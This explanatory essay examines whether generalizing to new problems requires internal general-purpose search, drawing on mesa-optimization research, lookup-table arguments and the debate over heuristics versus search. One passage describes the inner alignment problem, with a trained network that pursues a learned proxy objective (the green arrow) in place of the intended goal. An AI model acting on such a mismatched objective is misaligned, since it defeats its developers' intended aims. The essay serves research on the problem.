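# Does solving new problems require internal general-purpose search?

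## The claim and the argument for it

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, general-purpose search is a process that takes a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Some alignment researchers hold that a system must run such a process internally to solve genuinely new problems, because no set of learned rules could cover situations the system has never met. Others think that enough rules, suitably combined, would do, or that "search", "new" and "must" are too loose for the claim to be true or false as it stands.

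The intuition behind the claim comes from watching people. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) lists jobs that a man who helps run the online forum LessWrong did over a couple of years. He built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealt with neighbours' complaints at a party, drew up an invitation list of more than 100 names, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and organized the site's April Fools' jokes. He did most of these things only once and, by Wentworth's account, did a decent job of them. He had hardly any practice at these particular tasks, so practice at them can't explain how well he did. But although each job as a whole was new, it drew on skills such as telephoning, reading a calendar and asking favours, which were presumably old habits. Much of the dispute is about whether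 combining old habits in new ways would be enough.

Wentworth says that solving a problem takes gathering information, planning, and carrying out the plan, and that search covers only the planning.

### Networks, heuristics and optimizers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training procedure sets them by repeatedly running the network on many examples, scoring its outputs and shifting the parameters a little towards better scores. The training distribution is the range of examples used in training and how often each kind appears. Run time is when the trained network works on a given problem. Generalization is good performance on problems that did not occur in training. It can be modest, as with one more photograph of a cat, or large, as with a kind of task that no example resembled.

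A heuristic is a learned rule that maps recognized features of a situation directly to an answer, a step or a preference, without comparing alternatives. A chess player who castles early out of habit is following one. Search, in the narrow sense, generates several candidates, evaluates them and returns the best. The same player would be searching if they considered three moves, imagined the reply to each and picked the one that left the best position. General-purpose search is broader, since it is defined above by its inputs and outputs, and a process could qualify without ranking candidates.

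*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the base optimizer, because training searches through possible parameter settings. If the trained network also performs optimization, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", used as the opposite of "meta". Under the paper's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching.

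### Three programs for a maze

Suppose someone wants a program that gets from the entrance of a maze to the exit. The simplest candidate is a stored list of turns, such as left, left, right, and so on. The list works in its own maze and takes almost no computation to run, but it is useless in any other maze. It also grows with the length of the route, so a route with 200 junctions needs a list of 200 turns.

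A second candidate is the rule of keeping one hand on the left wall while walking. This one-line rule solves every maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, including new mazes, and the walker never compares routes. It fails when the goal lies inside a loop of passages cut off from the outer wall, because the walker follows the boundary back to the entrance without reaching the goal.

The third program is a path-finder that takes a map, a start and a goal. One simple version marks every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It then follows the marks backwards to read off a shortest route. A few dozen lines of code can solve any maze that has a solution. If only the goal changes, the same program returns a new route, so Wentworth calls it retargetable. Its drawback is the computation needed at run time, since it may have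 to visit nearly every cell before it answers.

A path-finder can search more efficiently by first exploring the cells closest to the goal in a straight line, a heuristic that ignores walls. Wentworth takes this as a model of how general planning keeps computation manageable: the planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution to guide work on the full one. Search can therefore use heuristics, and nobody in the dispute claims that a capable system would rely on search alone.

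The wall rule solves endless new mazes without comparing alternatives, which is a reason not to infer search too quickly from generalization. But the rule works only because mazes of one type share a structure, and it fails as soon as that structure changes.

### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. In a rich world, problems keep arising whose combinations of features never occurred in training.
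2. A fixed stock of heuristics gives good answers only near the cases on which training tuned them.
3. So a system must work out its answer to a new problem at run time, from the problem itself.
4. Working out answers at run time over a wide range of problems is general-purpose search.

Therefore a system that generalizes broadly runs such search internally.

Premise 1 is the least disputed. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, and a real situation has far more than thirty. Thane Ruthenis, another writer on the forum, supplied this step in a comment on Wentworth's post, and Wentworth agreed that his own argument had lacked it. Ruthenis argued that agents in the real world often face circumstances for which they could not have memorized even a nearly correct response, and that where failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards generality. Training that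 continues after release does not remove the difficulty, as Evan Hubinger argued in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, because the network still has to respond to each new case before anyone can correct it on that case. Premise 1 leaves open how new a new combination of old features really is.

Hubinger and colleagues support Premise 2 by comparing what each level of optimization has to achieve. The base optimizer must find heuristics that work in every case the network later meets, and it can fix a bad one only after the network has used it. A network that searches needs to find a good action only for the case in front of it. Wentworth gives an example of a heuristic that doesn't generalize: reducing the straight-line distance to the goal helps with road trips but not with moderating an online debate. He also observes that heuristics tend to depend much more on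 the environment than on the goal, which weakens the premise somewhat. For example, a person who is always short of time does well to fix the time slot first, whether planning a meeting, a holiday or an evening at the cinema. So "near the cases on which training tuned them" may cover a wide range of goals, provided the constraints of the environment stay the same.

Premise 3 assumes that either training has already prepared the answer or the system computes it on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues give a version of this in terms of optimization power, which measures how far a process narrows a space of options, with one bit for each halving. They hypothesize that reaching a given standard of performance always takes some minimum number of halvings, which can happen during training or at run time. If a problem did not come up in training, some of the narrowing has to happen at run time.

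But a model can do a lot at run time that few people would call search. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis considers a language model that is told a nonsense word equals −1 and then has to complete "3 plus" that word. The model answers 2, although the word had almost certainly never served as a variable in its training data. He explains this by saying that training has built something like an arithmetic module with blank fields, which the model fills in. He extends the explanation to ever more abstract modules, for solving equations and for mathematical reasoning in general. On that account, the model works out a new answer at run time but adapts only in ways that training laid down, so Premise 3 would be true and the conclusion false. Ruthenis himself believes that such a system lacks general intelligence, but he concedes that it has so many modules that it is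 very hard to find a problem it has no ready way to solve. For the same reason, this alternative to search is very hard to refute by observing the model's behaviour.

If "search" is meant in the broad sense, Premise 4 is close to true by definition, so the conclusion is modest. In the narrow sense, the premise is a substantial claim about mechanism, and it is open to the objection that a process might construct a single plan without ever ranking several.

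If the argument works, it shows that search happens somewhere in the system, but the claim that the search is internal to the network needs further support. Hubinger and colleagues note that the best algorithms of their day for Go, chess and shogi combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, which explores many possible continuations of the game. The system as a whole searches, but the network inside it may do no more than evaluate positions and suggest moves.

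### Where the claim comes from

The idea predates modern neural networks. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, which holds that systems that manipulate symbols solve problems by generating candidate structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. They generalized from about twenty years of programs and psychological experiments and did not claim to have proved the hypothesis. They also described how recognition can take over from search, citing an estimate that a chess master draws on about 50,000 stored patterns. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues shifted the question from hand-written programs to trained networks, asking under what conditions such a network would be an optimizer. Many readers had pictured search as trial and error and dismissed it as too wasteful to arise in training. In 2022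 Wentworth argued that search need not work that way and that training favours compact, general machinery.

### Three strengths of "requires"

These authors do not all mean the same thing when they link solving new problems to search, so an objection that refutes one version of the claim may not apply to another.

The strongest version of the claim is that general-purpose search is logically necessary, so no possible system could solve a wide range of new problems without it. A single conceivable counterexample would refute this, and an obvious candidate is a lookup table that stores a good answer for every possible input and computes nothing. Ruthenis comes closest to holding this version. He writes that general capability of the human kind "seems necessary" for any agent in the universe, and compares it to probability theory, whose rules he thinks anything that reasons correctly has to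 follow. But his reason is that an agent must operate in a world too large to fit inside its mind. That reason depends on limited memory, so it supports at most a weaker conclusion than the comparison with probability theory suggests.

The weaker conclusion is that search is necessary given realistic limits on memory, computation and training. Newell and Simon argued for this on the ground that any real problem-solver has scarce processing resources. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about chess. They think it plausible that, "assuming reasonable computational constraints", a network that played well without any hand-written search would have to learn something like a tree search. *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk from AI, makes a related claim. It argues that an AI that completes long and complex tasks in a large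 and surprising world needs general skills for anticipating obstacles and a disposition to keep using them. It calls this goal-orientedness "very close to necessary" for AI that surpasses humans. This claim is about behaviour, however, and a further argument is needed to show that the AI must use any particular algorithm. Whether search is necessary under realistic limits depends on how many heuristics a task would take, how much memory they would fill, and how many steps of computation the system may use before it has to act.

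The third version predicts that the usual training methods, applied to varied enough tasks, will produce networks that search, whether or not some other design could do the job. Wentworth's argument from compactness is of this kind, and Hubinger and colleagues mostly make the same kind of prediction. But they caution that when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, as they did with many models in 2019, training seems more likely to produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. Neither this version nor necessity under limits implies the other. Training might produce search where heuristics would have been enough, or fail to produce it where nothing else would work, in which case the network would do badly on new problems.

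Good training scores can't show whether a network searches or relies on heuristics. Hubinger pointed out on AXRP that the two kinds can give identical results on every training example and differ only on unfamiliar ones. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the network or test it well away from its training distribution.

Alignment researchers care whether a network searches because a network that does has its own objective, the standard by which it selects plans. This objective can differ from the one developers trained it for, a mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem. In Hubinger's example, a network learns to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. When someone then puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze, the network may skillfully navigate to the arrow and ignore the exit.

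## What counts as general-purpose search

Premise 4 treats working out answers at run time, over a wide range of problems, as general-purpose search. Whether that is right depends almost entirely on what "search" means. Some people define it by mechanism, asking whether the system compares options, while Wentworth defines it only by inputs and outputs. The two definitions classify textbook algorithms the same way but differ on human planning, which is the argument's main example.

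### Definitions by mechanism

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that runs an internal search guided by an explicit objective. They define it by internal structure because any behaviour can be described as ideal for some objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. They worry about systems with coherent but unsafe objectives, but they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. They therefore acknowledge that the link between this kind of search and danger is an assumption.

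Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), drops the requirement of an explicit objective. He uses "search" in the narrow sense and calls a process more "search-like" the more candidates it considers. His central examples are A*, the standard path-finding algorithm, and gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks. His central counterexample is a thermostat.

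Vendrov took this idea from Abram Demski, who argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimization" covers two different things. A selection process can produce any option in its space, get feedback on how good the option is, and try again. Only the final output matters, so bad attempts along the way waste only time. A control process gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and can steer but flies only one path. We can say that it hit a small target in a large space of possibilities only by comparing its flight with flights that never happened, and the result depends on which of those we count.

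A guided missile may even contain a simple model for tracking its target, and compute its course from that model by explicit formulae. Hubinger and colleagues still wouldn't count it as an optimizer, because it never compares courses. This is a difficulty for Premise 4 on the narrow reading, because the missile works out its response at run time, on a flight that nobody rehearsed, without search. To defend the premise, its supporters would have to show that no controller of this kind could handle a wide range of problems. Demski partly supports them. He thinks the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. A chess program is a controller in that every move counts towards the result of the game, and it picks each move by examining many possible moves. But Demski also thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage, and he gives plants as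 an example of something that achieves complicated goals with no visible target represented inside.

The border between selection and control is hard to draw. An efficient search has to choose which candidate to evaluate next, and since each evaluation uses up computation, that choice is itself a control problem. Demski tried several criteria and found a counterexample to each. If selection means getting perfect feedback on every option, then the search inside a chess program doesn't qualify, because it relies on rough estimates of positions. If selection means that only the end result matters, evolution fits badly, although natural selection is a very clear case of selection. He finally suggested that the distinction may be better for classifying ways of analysing a system than for classifying systems, and admitted that he was still somewhat confused.

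Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, requires less of a search than Vendrov does. He says a search makes proposals and evaluates them, and one proposal can be enough. His example is fitting a line to data by least squares, which has an exact formula. A person recognizes the type of problem, recalls the formula, thinks "yes, this will work", and applies it. Sourbut calls the formula itself a powerful heuristic. The search is the process that proposed and evaluated it, which might have come up with a different method or rejected this one because the data had too many dimensions.

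Researchers who open up trained networks need something they can look for. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, lists four components of a search algorithm:

- a representation of states;
- a transition model, which gives the states that each action leads to;
- a heuristic, which determines the state to explore next;
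- a value function, which determines the final choice of plan.

In A*, the heuristic adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance left, and the final choice is based on the actual length of the finished route. In chess programs such as Stockfish, rules for ordering and discarding moves serve as the heuristic, and a learned evaluation scores the positions at the end of each line of play. "Heuristic" here means a guide used within a search, unlike the heuristics of Premise 2, which replace search. The four-component list is also stricter than Vendrov's definition because it requires a transition model. A process that scored a hundred ready-made answers and returned the best would be a search under Vendrov's definition, but it would lack a transition model.

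### Problem in, plan out

Many readers had pictured search as producing complete candidate solutions and throwing out the bad ones, which Wentworth calls "babble and prune". He thinks people rarely plan like that. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores, so the choice of store can wait. Their calendar is nearly full, so they first look for a free slot, and then pick a store near whatever they are doing before or after it. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, which points to a slot at the end of the day. They deal with one constraint at a time, starting with the tightest because it rules out the most options, and never compare complete plans.

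Planning one decision at a time can reduce the number of options to consider. With 10 possible times, 12 stores and 5 routes, there are 600 complete plans. Someone who chooses the time, then the store, then the route considers at most 27 options, provided they never have to change an earlier choice. Each additional decision multiplies the number of complete plans but only adds to the number of options the step-by-step planner considers.

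This is why Wentworth prefers the broad sense of general-purpose search, which leaves open how the process gets from problem to plan. Evaluating a plan's consequences tests whether the process has worked, but need not be a step in the process. The process should handle a broad range of problems, ideally within some realistic environment, but it need not handle every problem someone could state, which would be computationally hopeless.

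For Wentworth, the defining feature of such a process is that it is retargetable, and he explains why this matters with a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. A* finds good routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as San Francisco, Sacramento and Portland, and builds on those instead of listing and comparing complete routes. Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A program that accepts any start and destination can solve it recursively, by running itself with "Sacramento" in place of "Seattle", and can do the same for shorter stretches. A program with Seattle built into every step couldn't do this. So a component that accepts any goal is useful even to a system with only one final goal, because reaching that goal involves reaching different subgoals. *Searching for Search* (Kees et al., 2022) makes the same point about networks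 trained on a single objective.

A planner can store the solution to a recurring subproblem and reuse it. Wentworth doesn't call stored solutions heuristics, because he sees them as speeding up a search without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq objected in a comment that storing a solution and simplifying the problem are the same trick, since both replace a hard problem with an easier, related one. If he is right, even an undisputed search algorithm may rely partly on recall.

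Kees and colleagues do not define search and admit that "we don't even know what 'search' is". They observe that the accepted examples all narrow a large space of candidates to one that meets some criterion. This narrowing can be measured in bits, which can come from generating and evaluating candidates, compressing the space, or finding constraints. Chess masters compress the space by remembering groups of pieces as single units, so they have fewer arrangements to think about. They lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A threat is an example of a constraint, because every successful plan must deal with it. A player who spots one has ruled out a huge number of plans without examining any of them. The candidates in such a search may be threats rather than moves or plans, so a researcher who looked inside a network for a list of complete plans could miss the search.

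### Seven cases

Three more cases help compare the definitions. Gaussian elimination solves a set of linear equations by subtracting multiples of one equation from another until the unknowns can be read off. Monte Carlo tree search is a version of tree search that focuses on the moves that have turned out best so far. A chess policy network takes a position and outputs a move in a single pass, with no external tree search.

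| Case | Options scored by an explicit internal objective | Many candidates evaluated, best returned | Wide class of problems in, plan out | Proposals made, then weighed | Large space narrowed at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | Yes, if it covers enough problems | No | No, the narrowing happened when someone filled it |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | Barely: on or off is one bit |
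| Gaussian elimination | No | No | Disputed | No, unless something weighs whether to use it | Yes |
| A* path-finding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it accepts many games or goals | Yes | Yes |
| Chess policy network, one pass | Depends on its inner workings | Probably not | No, it only plays chess | Depends on its inner workings | Yes |
| Person planning a shopping trip | Unclear | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

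The verdicts agree on A* and tree search, since everybody had those algorithms in mind when they wrote their definitions, but the reasons differ. Vendrov counts gradient descent and A* because on realistic problems they evaluate the objective on millions of candidates. Wentworth counts gradient descent because it accepts almost any objective, and he says almost all of its efficiency comes from the slope, which shows the direction to move in, rather than from evaluating candidates directly.

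The policy network is hard to place for a different reason. Vendrov expects that it doesn't search, unlike the full AlphaZero program, which combines such a network with tree search and considers tens of thousands of positions before each move. But he is unsure, because the network was trained to imitate the results of that tree search. We can't apply the definitions by mechanism until somebody looks inside the network. The last column does classify it, but the criterion there, narrowing, is too broad. All searches may narrow a space of possibilities, but so do many other processes. A network that sorts photographs narrows a vast space of possible images to one label, and Kees and colleagues cite that case as something that doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about.

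Hubinger and colleagues count people as optimizers in general, but it's less clear that the shopper's way of planning fits their definition, since the shopper doesn't score complete plans and may have no single objective to score them against. The "barely" in Vendrov's column is his own judgment. He guesses that people working on a problem directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, and he calls such reasoning "not very search-like".

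### A dilemma for Premise 4

Critics of the broad definition say it covers too much, and the same breadth makes Premise 4 nearly a tautology. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition describes any optimization process, including Gaussian elimination, and Sourbut thought it might include the least-squares formula. Another reader complained that it seemed to cover lookup tables and "literally every way to solve problems".

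Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, because search is about general problem solving. He added that AI researchers have historically used the word this way, and that the arguments about learned optimizers depend on this sense. This restriction excludes the thermostat and a list of turns for one maze. It probably also excludes Gaussian elimination, although linear equations come up in so many places that it is debatable whether they form a narrow class.

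The broad definition doesn't exclude a large enough lookup table. A hypothetical table with an entry for every problem isn't specific to a few of them. Judged only by behaviour, it is also retargetable, since a new goal leads to a different entry and so to a different plan. Such a table is the obvious counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that search is logically necessary, but if the table itself counts as general-purpose search, it doesn't refute the claim. Sceptics also propose a library of heuristics as the alternative to search. If such a library handles a wide enough range of problems and goals, the broad definition counts it as search too, and the two sides no longer disagree.

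The obvious repair is to define retargetability structurally, so that one piece of machinery must serve many goals, with the goal supplied from outside it. Kees and colleagues describe a search like this, in which the target is separate from the algorithm that pursues it. This definition excludes the lookup table, because its entries are all separate from one another. But it also means that Premise 4 is no longer a tautology. The premise now needs an argument that a system which solves many kinds of problem must have such shared machinery, rather than many partial solutions with a goal as one more input.

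People may not satisfy the narrow definition. The argument began with a man who did many unfamiliar jobs well. If he did them by fixing constraints one after another, he is evidence that problem-solving can be general with very little comparison of candidates, which is nearly the opposite of what the narrow claim needs. A reasonable reply is that every constraint-based plan may include small searches at its lowest level. Leon Lang pointed out in a comment that chess players do sometimes run through possible moves and evaluate them, and that when a person asks a computer for open stores, the computer goes through a list of all of them. Wentworth accepted that plans can include such searches but thought this did little harm to his view, because most of the effort goes into dividing a large problem into small ones, and trying out candidates is easy after that. That seems right, but it means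 that comparing candidates is a minor part of how people plan.

Arguments for the claim can switch between the two definitions unnoticed. The evidence from human versatility supports search in the broad sense, but the worry about a network with its own objective comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who defined optimizers in the narrow sense. Wentworth's view that the broad sense is what matters for learned optimizers would connect the evidence to the worry, but it needs an argument that a process that returns good plans for many goals must also contain an objective for selecting them.

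Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, suggested in another comment that Wentworth call his process "general-purpose planning", since it takes a goal and produces a plan, and "search" suggests the enumeration that Wentworth wants to avoid. Turner then noticed that "planning" also has unwanted associations, from the AI field of that name. Wentworth declined because he wanted readers to think of A* and tree search, which don't look like babble and prune either. Some research on networks already uses the words in something like Turner's way. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes evidence that a Sokoban-playing network has a "search-based" internal planning mechanism, a phrase that treats search as one possible way of planning. In that usage, the claim that new problems require planning at run time sounds fairly unremarkable, and the open question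 is whether the planning has to work by search.

### Search by degrees

One way to avoid the dilemma is to treat search as a matter of degree. Vendrov accepted, in reply to a reader, that search lies on a continuum, from programs that enumerate actions and evaluate their consequences to programs that map an input directly to an action. He thought a network that runs five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers before it answers contains a search but isn't very search-like, because whatever sets up the starting point does nearly all of the optimizing.

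Measuring in bits lets us estimate how much a search contributes. Suppose a problem has 2^100 possible plans, so picking one takes 100 bits of narrowing. If learned heuristics propose 16 plans and the system compares them and keeps the best, the heuristics contribute 96 bits and the comparison contributes 4. Comparing a million plans would contribute only about 20. These figures are crude because they ignore how good the plans are, and the last few bits may separate a mediocre plan from an excellent one. Still, a system can run a search in the strict sense and owe most of its success to the heuristics that supply the candidates. As Vendrov notes, an infinitely efficient search never considers a bad option, and then it is hard to tell from control.

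Beren Millidge makes a slightly different distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer, such as tree search, computes a solution to each problem as it arises. An amortized optimizer learns a function from problems to solutions by studying many solved examples, then applies it to new problems. The term comes from accounting, because the computation used for learning is spread over many later uses that each take little computation. A chess program that works by tree search needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best solution, while the amortized one would still produce only the best guess its examples support.

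The policy network in the table is an amortized optimizer, and AlphaZero as a whole is a hybrid that uses learned predictions to give its tree search a good starting point. Millidge thinks people are hybrids too. On familiar tasks, or when tired or distracted, they respond almost entirely from habit, but on hard new problems they can plan deliberately if they have the energy. They also switch between the two depending on the task, which the usual hybrid programs can't do because their designers fixed in advance where the learned part is used.

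If search comes in degrees, the claim that new problems require it could mean several things. One is that the solver has to narrow the possibilities somehow at run time. This follows almost directly from Premise 3, and few sceptics would deny it. Gaussian elimination, a good controller or a library of heuristics might all meet this requirement.

The claim could also mean that some of the narrowing has to come from comparing candidates, with the amount depending on the problem. Vendrov allows that search may be the natural solution in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Someone writing down a route through such a maze can't recognize the right branch by its appearance and has to follow the branches to see where they lead. A shopping trip needs far less of this because it is full of regularities. On this reading, the claim could be true of some new problems and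 false of others, and knowing that a problem is new wouldn't be enough to tell which.

General-purpose search could also mean that the system must contain one component that serves many different goals. The shopper plausibly has such a component but compares very few candidates. A chess engine that examines thousands of positions for every move can lack one, if its programmers have built the aim of winning so deeply into its rules for ordering and judging moves that they would have to rewrite most of the engine to give it a new goal.

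## Whether stored responses can cover new situations

Under any meaning of "search", the argument for it starts with the fact that the world presents more situations than any system could store answers for. A system that relies on stored answers will therefore eventually meet a problem it has no good answer to. Philosophers were debating the extreme case, a complete lookup table with an answer for every situation, decades before anyone asked whether trained networks search.

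### A table for conversation and a table for sums

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a person. The machine's programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's remarks are sensible. They might keep the replies consistent by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After the judge's second remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply it gives.

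Block also considers the objection that his machine would be too large to build. By one estimate there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he guesses that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A design that needs less storage keeps one reply to each thing the judge might say and arranges the replies as a branching tree. But the judge still contributes about 50 of the 100 sentences, so the same estimates leave some 10^750 branches. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

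Block's table also refutes the strongest version of the claim that solving new problems requires search, at least on definitions that don't count the table itself as search. A defender could reply that the table never solves a new problem, since its programmers dealt with every problem in advance and did the searching themselves. But Block points out that the table could logically come into existence by chance, without any programmers. This is so improbable that the strongest version of the claim matters little to anyone who studies real systems.

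Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) considers how large a table of stored answers would have to be for a task much simpler than conversation, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Someone who can't add looks up the sum in a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and the last leads to the sum. The list of numbers fits on one page, but the book needs 10^200 entries, far more than Levesque's generous figure of 10^100 atoms in the universe. He estimates that no one could build a book with more than about 10^20 stored numbers, and a randomly chosen list would have one chance in 10^180 of being in a book that size.

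Book B does the same job but is only about as long as a pamphlet. It has a 10-by-10 table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures. The first looks up the sum of two digits. The second uses three lookups to add one digit to a running total. The third repeats the second down a column of twenty digits, and the fourth works through the ten columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. Book B therefore uses 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries instead of one lookup in a table of 10^200 entries.

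Some methods of addition combine a stored table with computation. Levesque's Book D handles two digits at a time with a table of 10,000 entries, and Book C handles whole ten-digit numbers with a table of 10^20. In binary, four entries are enough. Levesque counts all of these as addition, since each takes the problem apart, looks up the pieces and puts the answers together. A larger table saves steps but takes more memory. A network has fixed memory and a fixed number of steps, so a pure table is not a serious candidate, and the useful comparison is between different mixtures of storage and computation.

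### What the count leaves standing

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives a test for whether a program of known length could be a lookup table. A table must contain some code for each input and each output. If someone tries the program on N inputs and all 2N input and output strings are different, each string needs its own code, so even with the best possible compression the table takes at least 2N × log2(2N) bits. A program that computes the answers stays the same length however many inputs anyone tries. So if a program of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, gives right answers for 502 inputs, with all 1,004 strings different, it can't be a table. Repeated outputs take up less room in a table, so a tester does best to choose inputs with varied answers.

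Harwood acknowledges that the test is quite weak. A program that passes may compute a different function that happens to match the intended one on the tested inputs. It may also look up part of the answer in a table. For example, a program can square the last digit of any number by finding that digit and looking up its square in a list of ten. One reader remarked that almost all real programs mix algorithm and lookup in this way. Another described a program that can check an answer but has no method for finding one, so it tries every possible answer until one passes.

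This last program is search in the narrow sense. Book B isn't, because none of its 600 lookups involves comparing one candidate sum with another. The count applies equally to both, since both are short and cover far more cases than they store. It is therefore good evidence for Premise 3, that a system must work out its answer to a new problem at run time, but it doesn't support Premise 4 on the narrow reading. Addition doesn't qualify on the broad reading either, because it is a single kind of problem, and the count alone can't show that a system needs anything more general than a collection of such procedures.

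In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) consider someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. A table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals, which is infeasible in any complex setting. They conclude that whatever picks the best action must contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action, in effect a world model. But with their own numbers, a simple rule is enough. Getting wet scores −10 and exercise scores +5, so walking is worth 5 − 10p when the chance of rain is p, or −3 when that chance is 80 per cent. If the bus is always worth 0, the rule "walk if the chance of rain is below one half" gives the best choice for every value of p, and a person can follow it without predicting the outcome of either action.

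The rule's weakness is that it depends on the values used to set it. If someone buys a good raincoat and no longer minds the rain, the threshold of one half is wrong, but a person who knows why it was chosen can work out a new one. Adlam and colleagues' argument is stronger here. They argue that a system with a model can respond sensibly to new goals as well as new inputs. They also cite theorems about agents that succeed across many tasks, though these theorems rest on their own assumptions. They concede that the distinction is a matter of degree, since even a system that models its environment relies largely on similarities to earlier cases.

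### How strongly features interact

Sceptics of internal search propose that a trained network instead uses a library of heuristics. The network stores responses to features of situations, rather than to whole situations, and combines them. How large the library must be depends on how the features interact.

Suppose someone planning a party wants to score how well a particular plan would go. The situation has 20 attributes, such as the number of guests, the budget and the size of the room, and each can take 10 values, so there are 10^20 possible situations. If each attribute contributes to the score independently, the planner needs only 200 stored numbers (20 × 10) and can get the score by adding the 20 that apply. If the scores contain no random error, 181 well-chosen examples are enough to learn the score for every possible situation.

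Attributes often don't contribute independently. A large number of guests may matter a lot if the neighbours are impatient but hardly at all if the neighbours are away. If pairs of attributes interact, the library needs a 10-by-10 table for each of the 190 pairs, or 19,000 entries. Interactions among larger groups of attributes need more entries.

| Size of the groups that interact | Number of such groups | Entries to store |
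|---|---|---|
| 1 (no interaction) | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 190 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1,140,000 |
| 5 | 15,504 | about 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 184,756 | about 1.8 × 10^15 |
| 20 (all interact) | 1 | 10^20 |

If each parameter stored one entry, a network with a trillion parameters would have room for every group of seven attributes but not for every group of eight. Training would also have to fill in the entries, which would take nearly 400 billion examples for groups of seven.

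We can infer very little from the figure of 10^20 about whether stored responses can cover the situations, because it is the same in every row while the library grows from 200 entries to 10^20. Premise 1 is that the world is rich, meaning that it has many features and many combinations of them, but this leaves open which row describes it. Adlam and colleagues likewise allow that interpolating between known cases can work when the environment has a suitable structure, and say it fails when features interact in ways that aren't obvious. None of these arguments includes a measurement of how strongly features interact in real tasks, which presumably varies from task to task.

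Strong interaction doesn't always require a large memory, however. Suppose each of the 20 attributes is written as a digit, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. Knowing 19 of the attributes tells you nothing about the answer, because the last one could make it any digit, so tables for smaller groups of attributes wouldn't help. But adding up the digits takes only 19 easy steps. This is Levesque's point again, that the bottom row of the table applies only if nobody has a procedure that captures the pattern.

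If there is no pattern, search may not help much either. A lock with 20 dials of 10 digits has 10^20 settings, and trying one dial on its own gives no clue about whether it is right. A table of past locks would not help open a new one. Search could open it by testing complete settings, but trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

### Senses of "new"

The count applies differently to different kinds of new problem, and the argument often runs them together.

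In the mildest case, only the exact input is new. The person with the rule about rain may never have seen a forecast of 37 per cent, but the rule covers it. Most photographs that a trained network classifies are new in this way.

A situation can also be a new combination of familiar parts. In the party example, all 200 attribute values could be familiar even though the particular set of 20 has never occurred. The table above covers this case. A library of stored responses works if the interactions involve only small groups that training covered, and fails if the outcome depends on a larger group that has never occurred together. Experiments are needed to determine how well a trained network handles such combinations.

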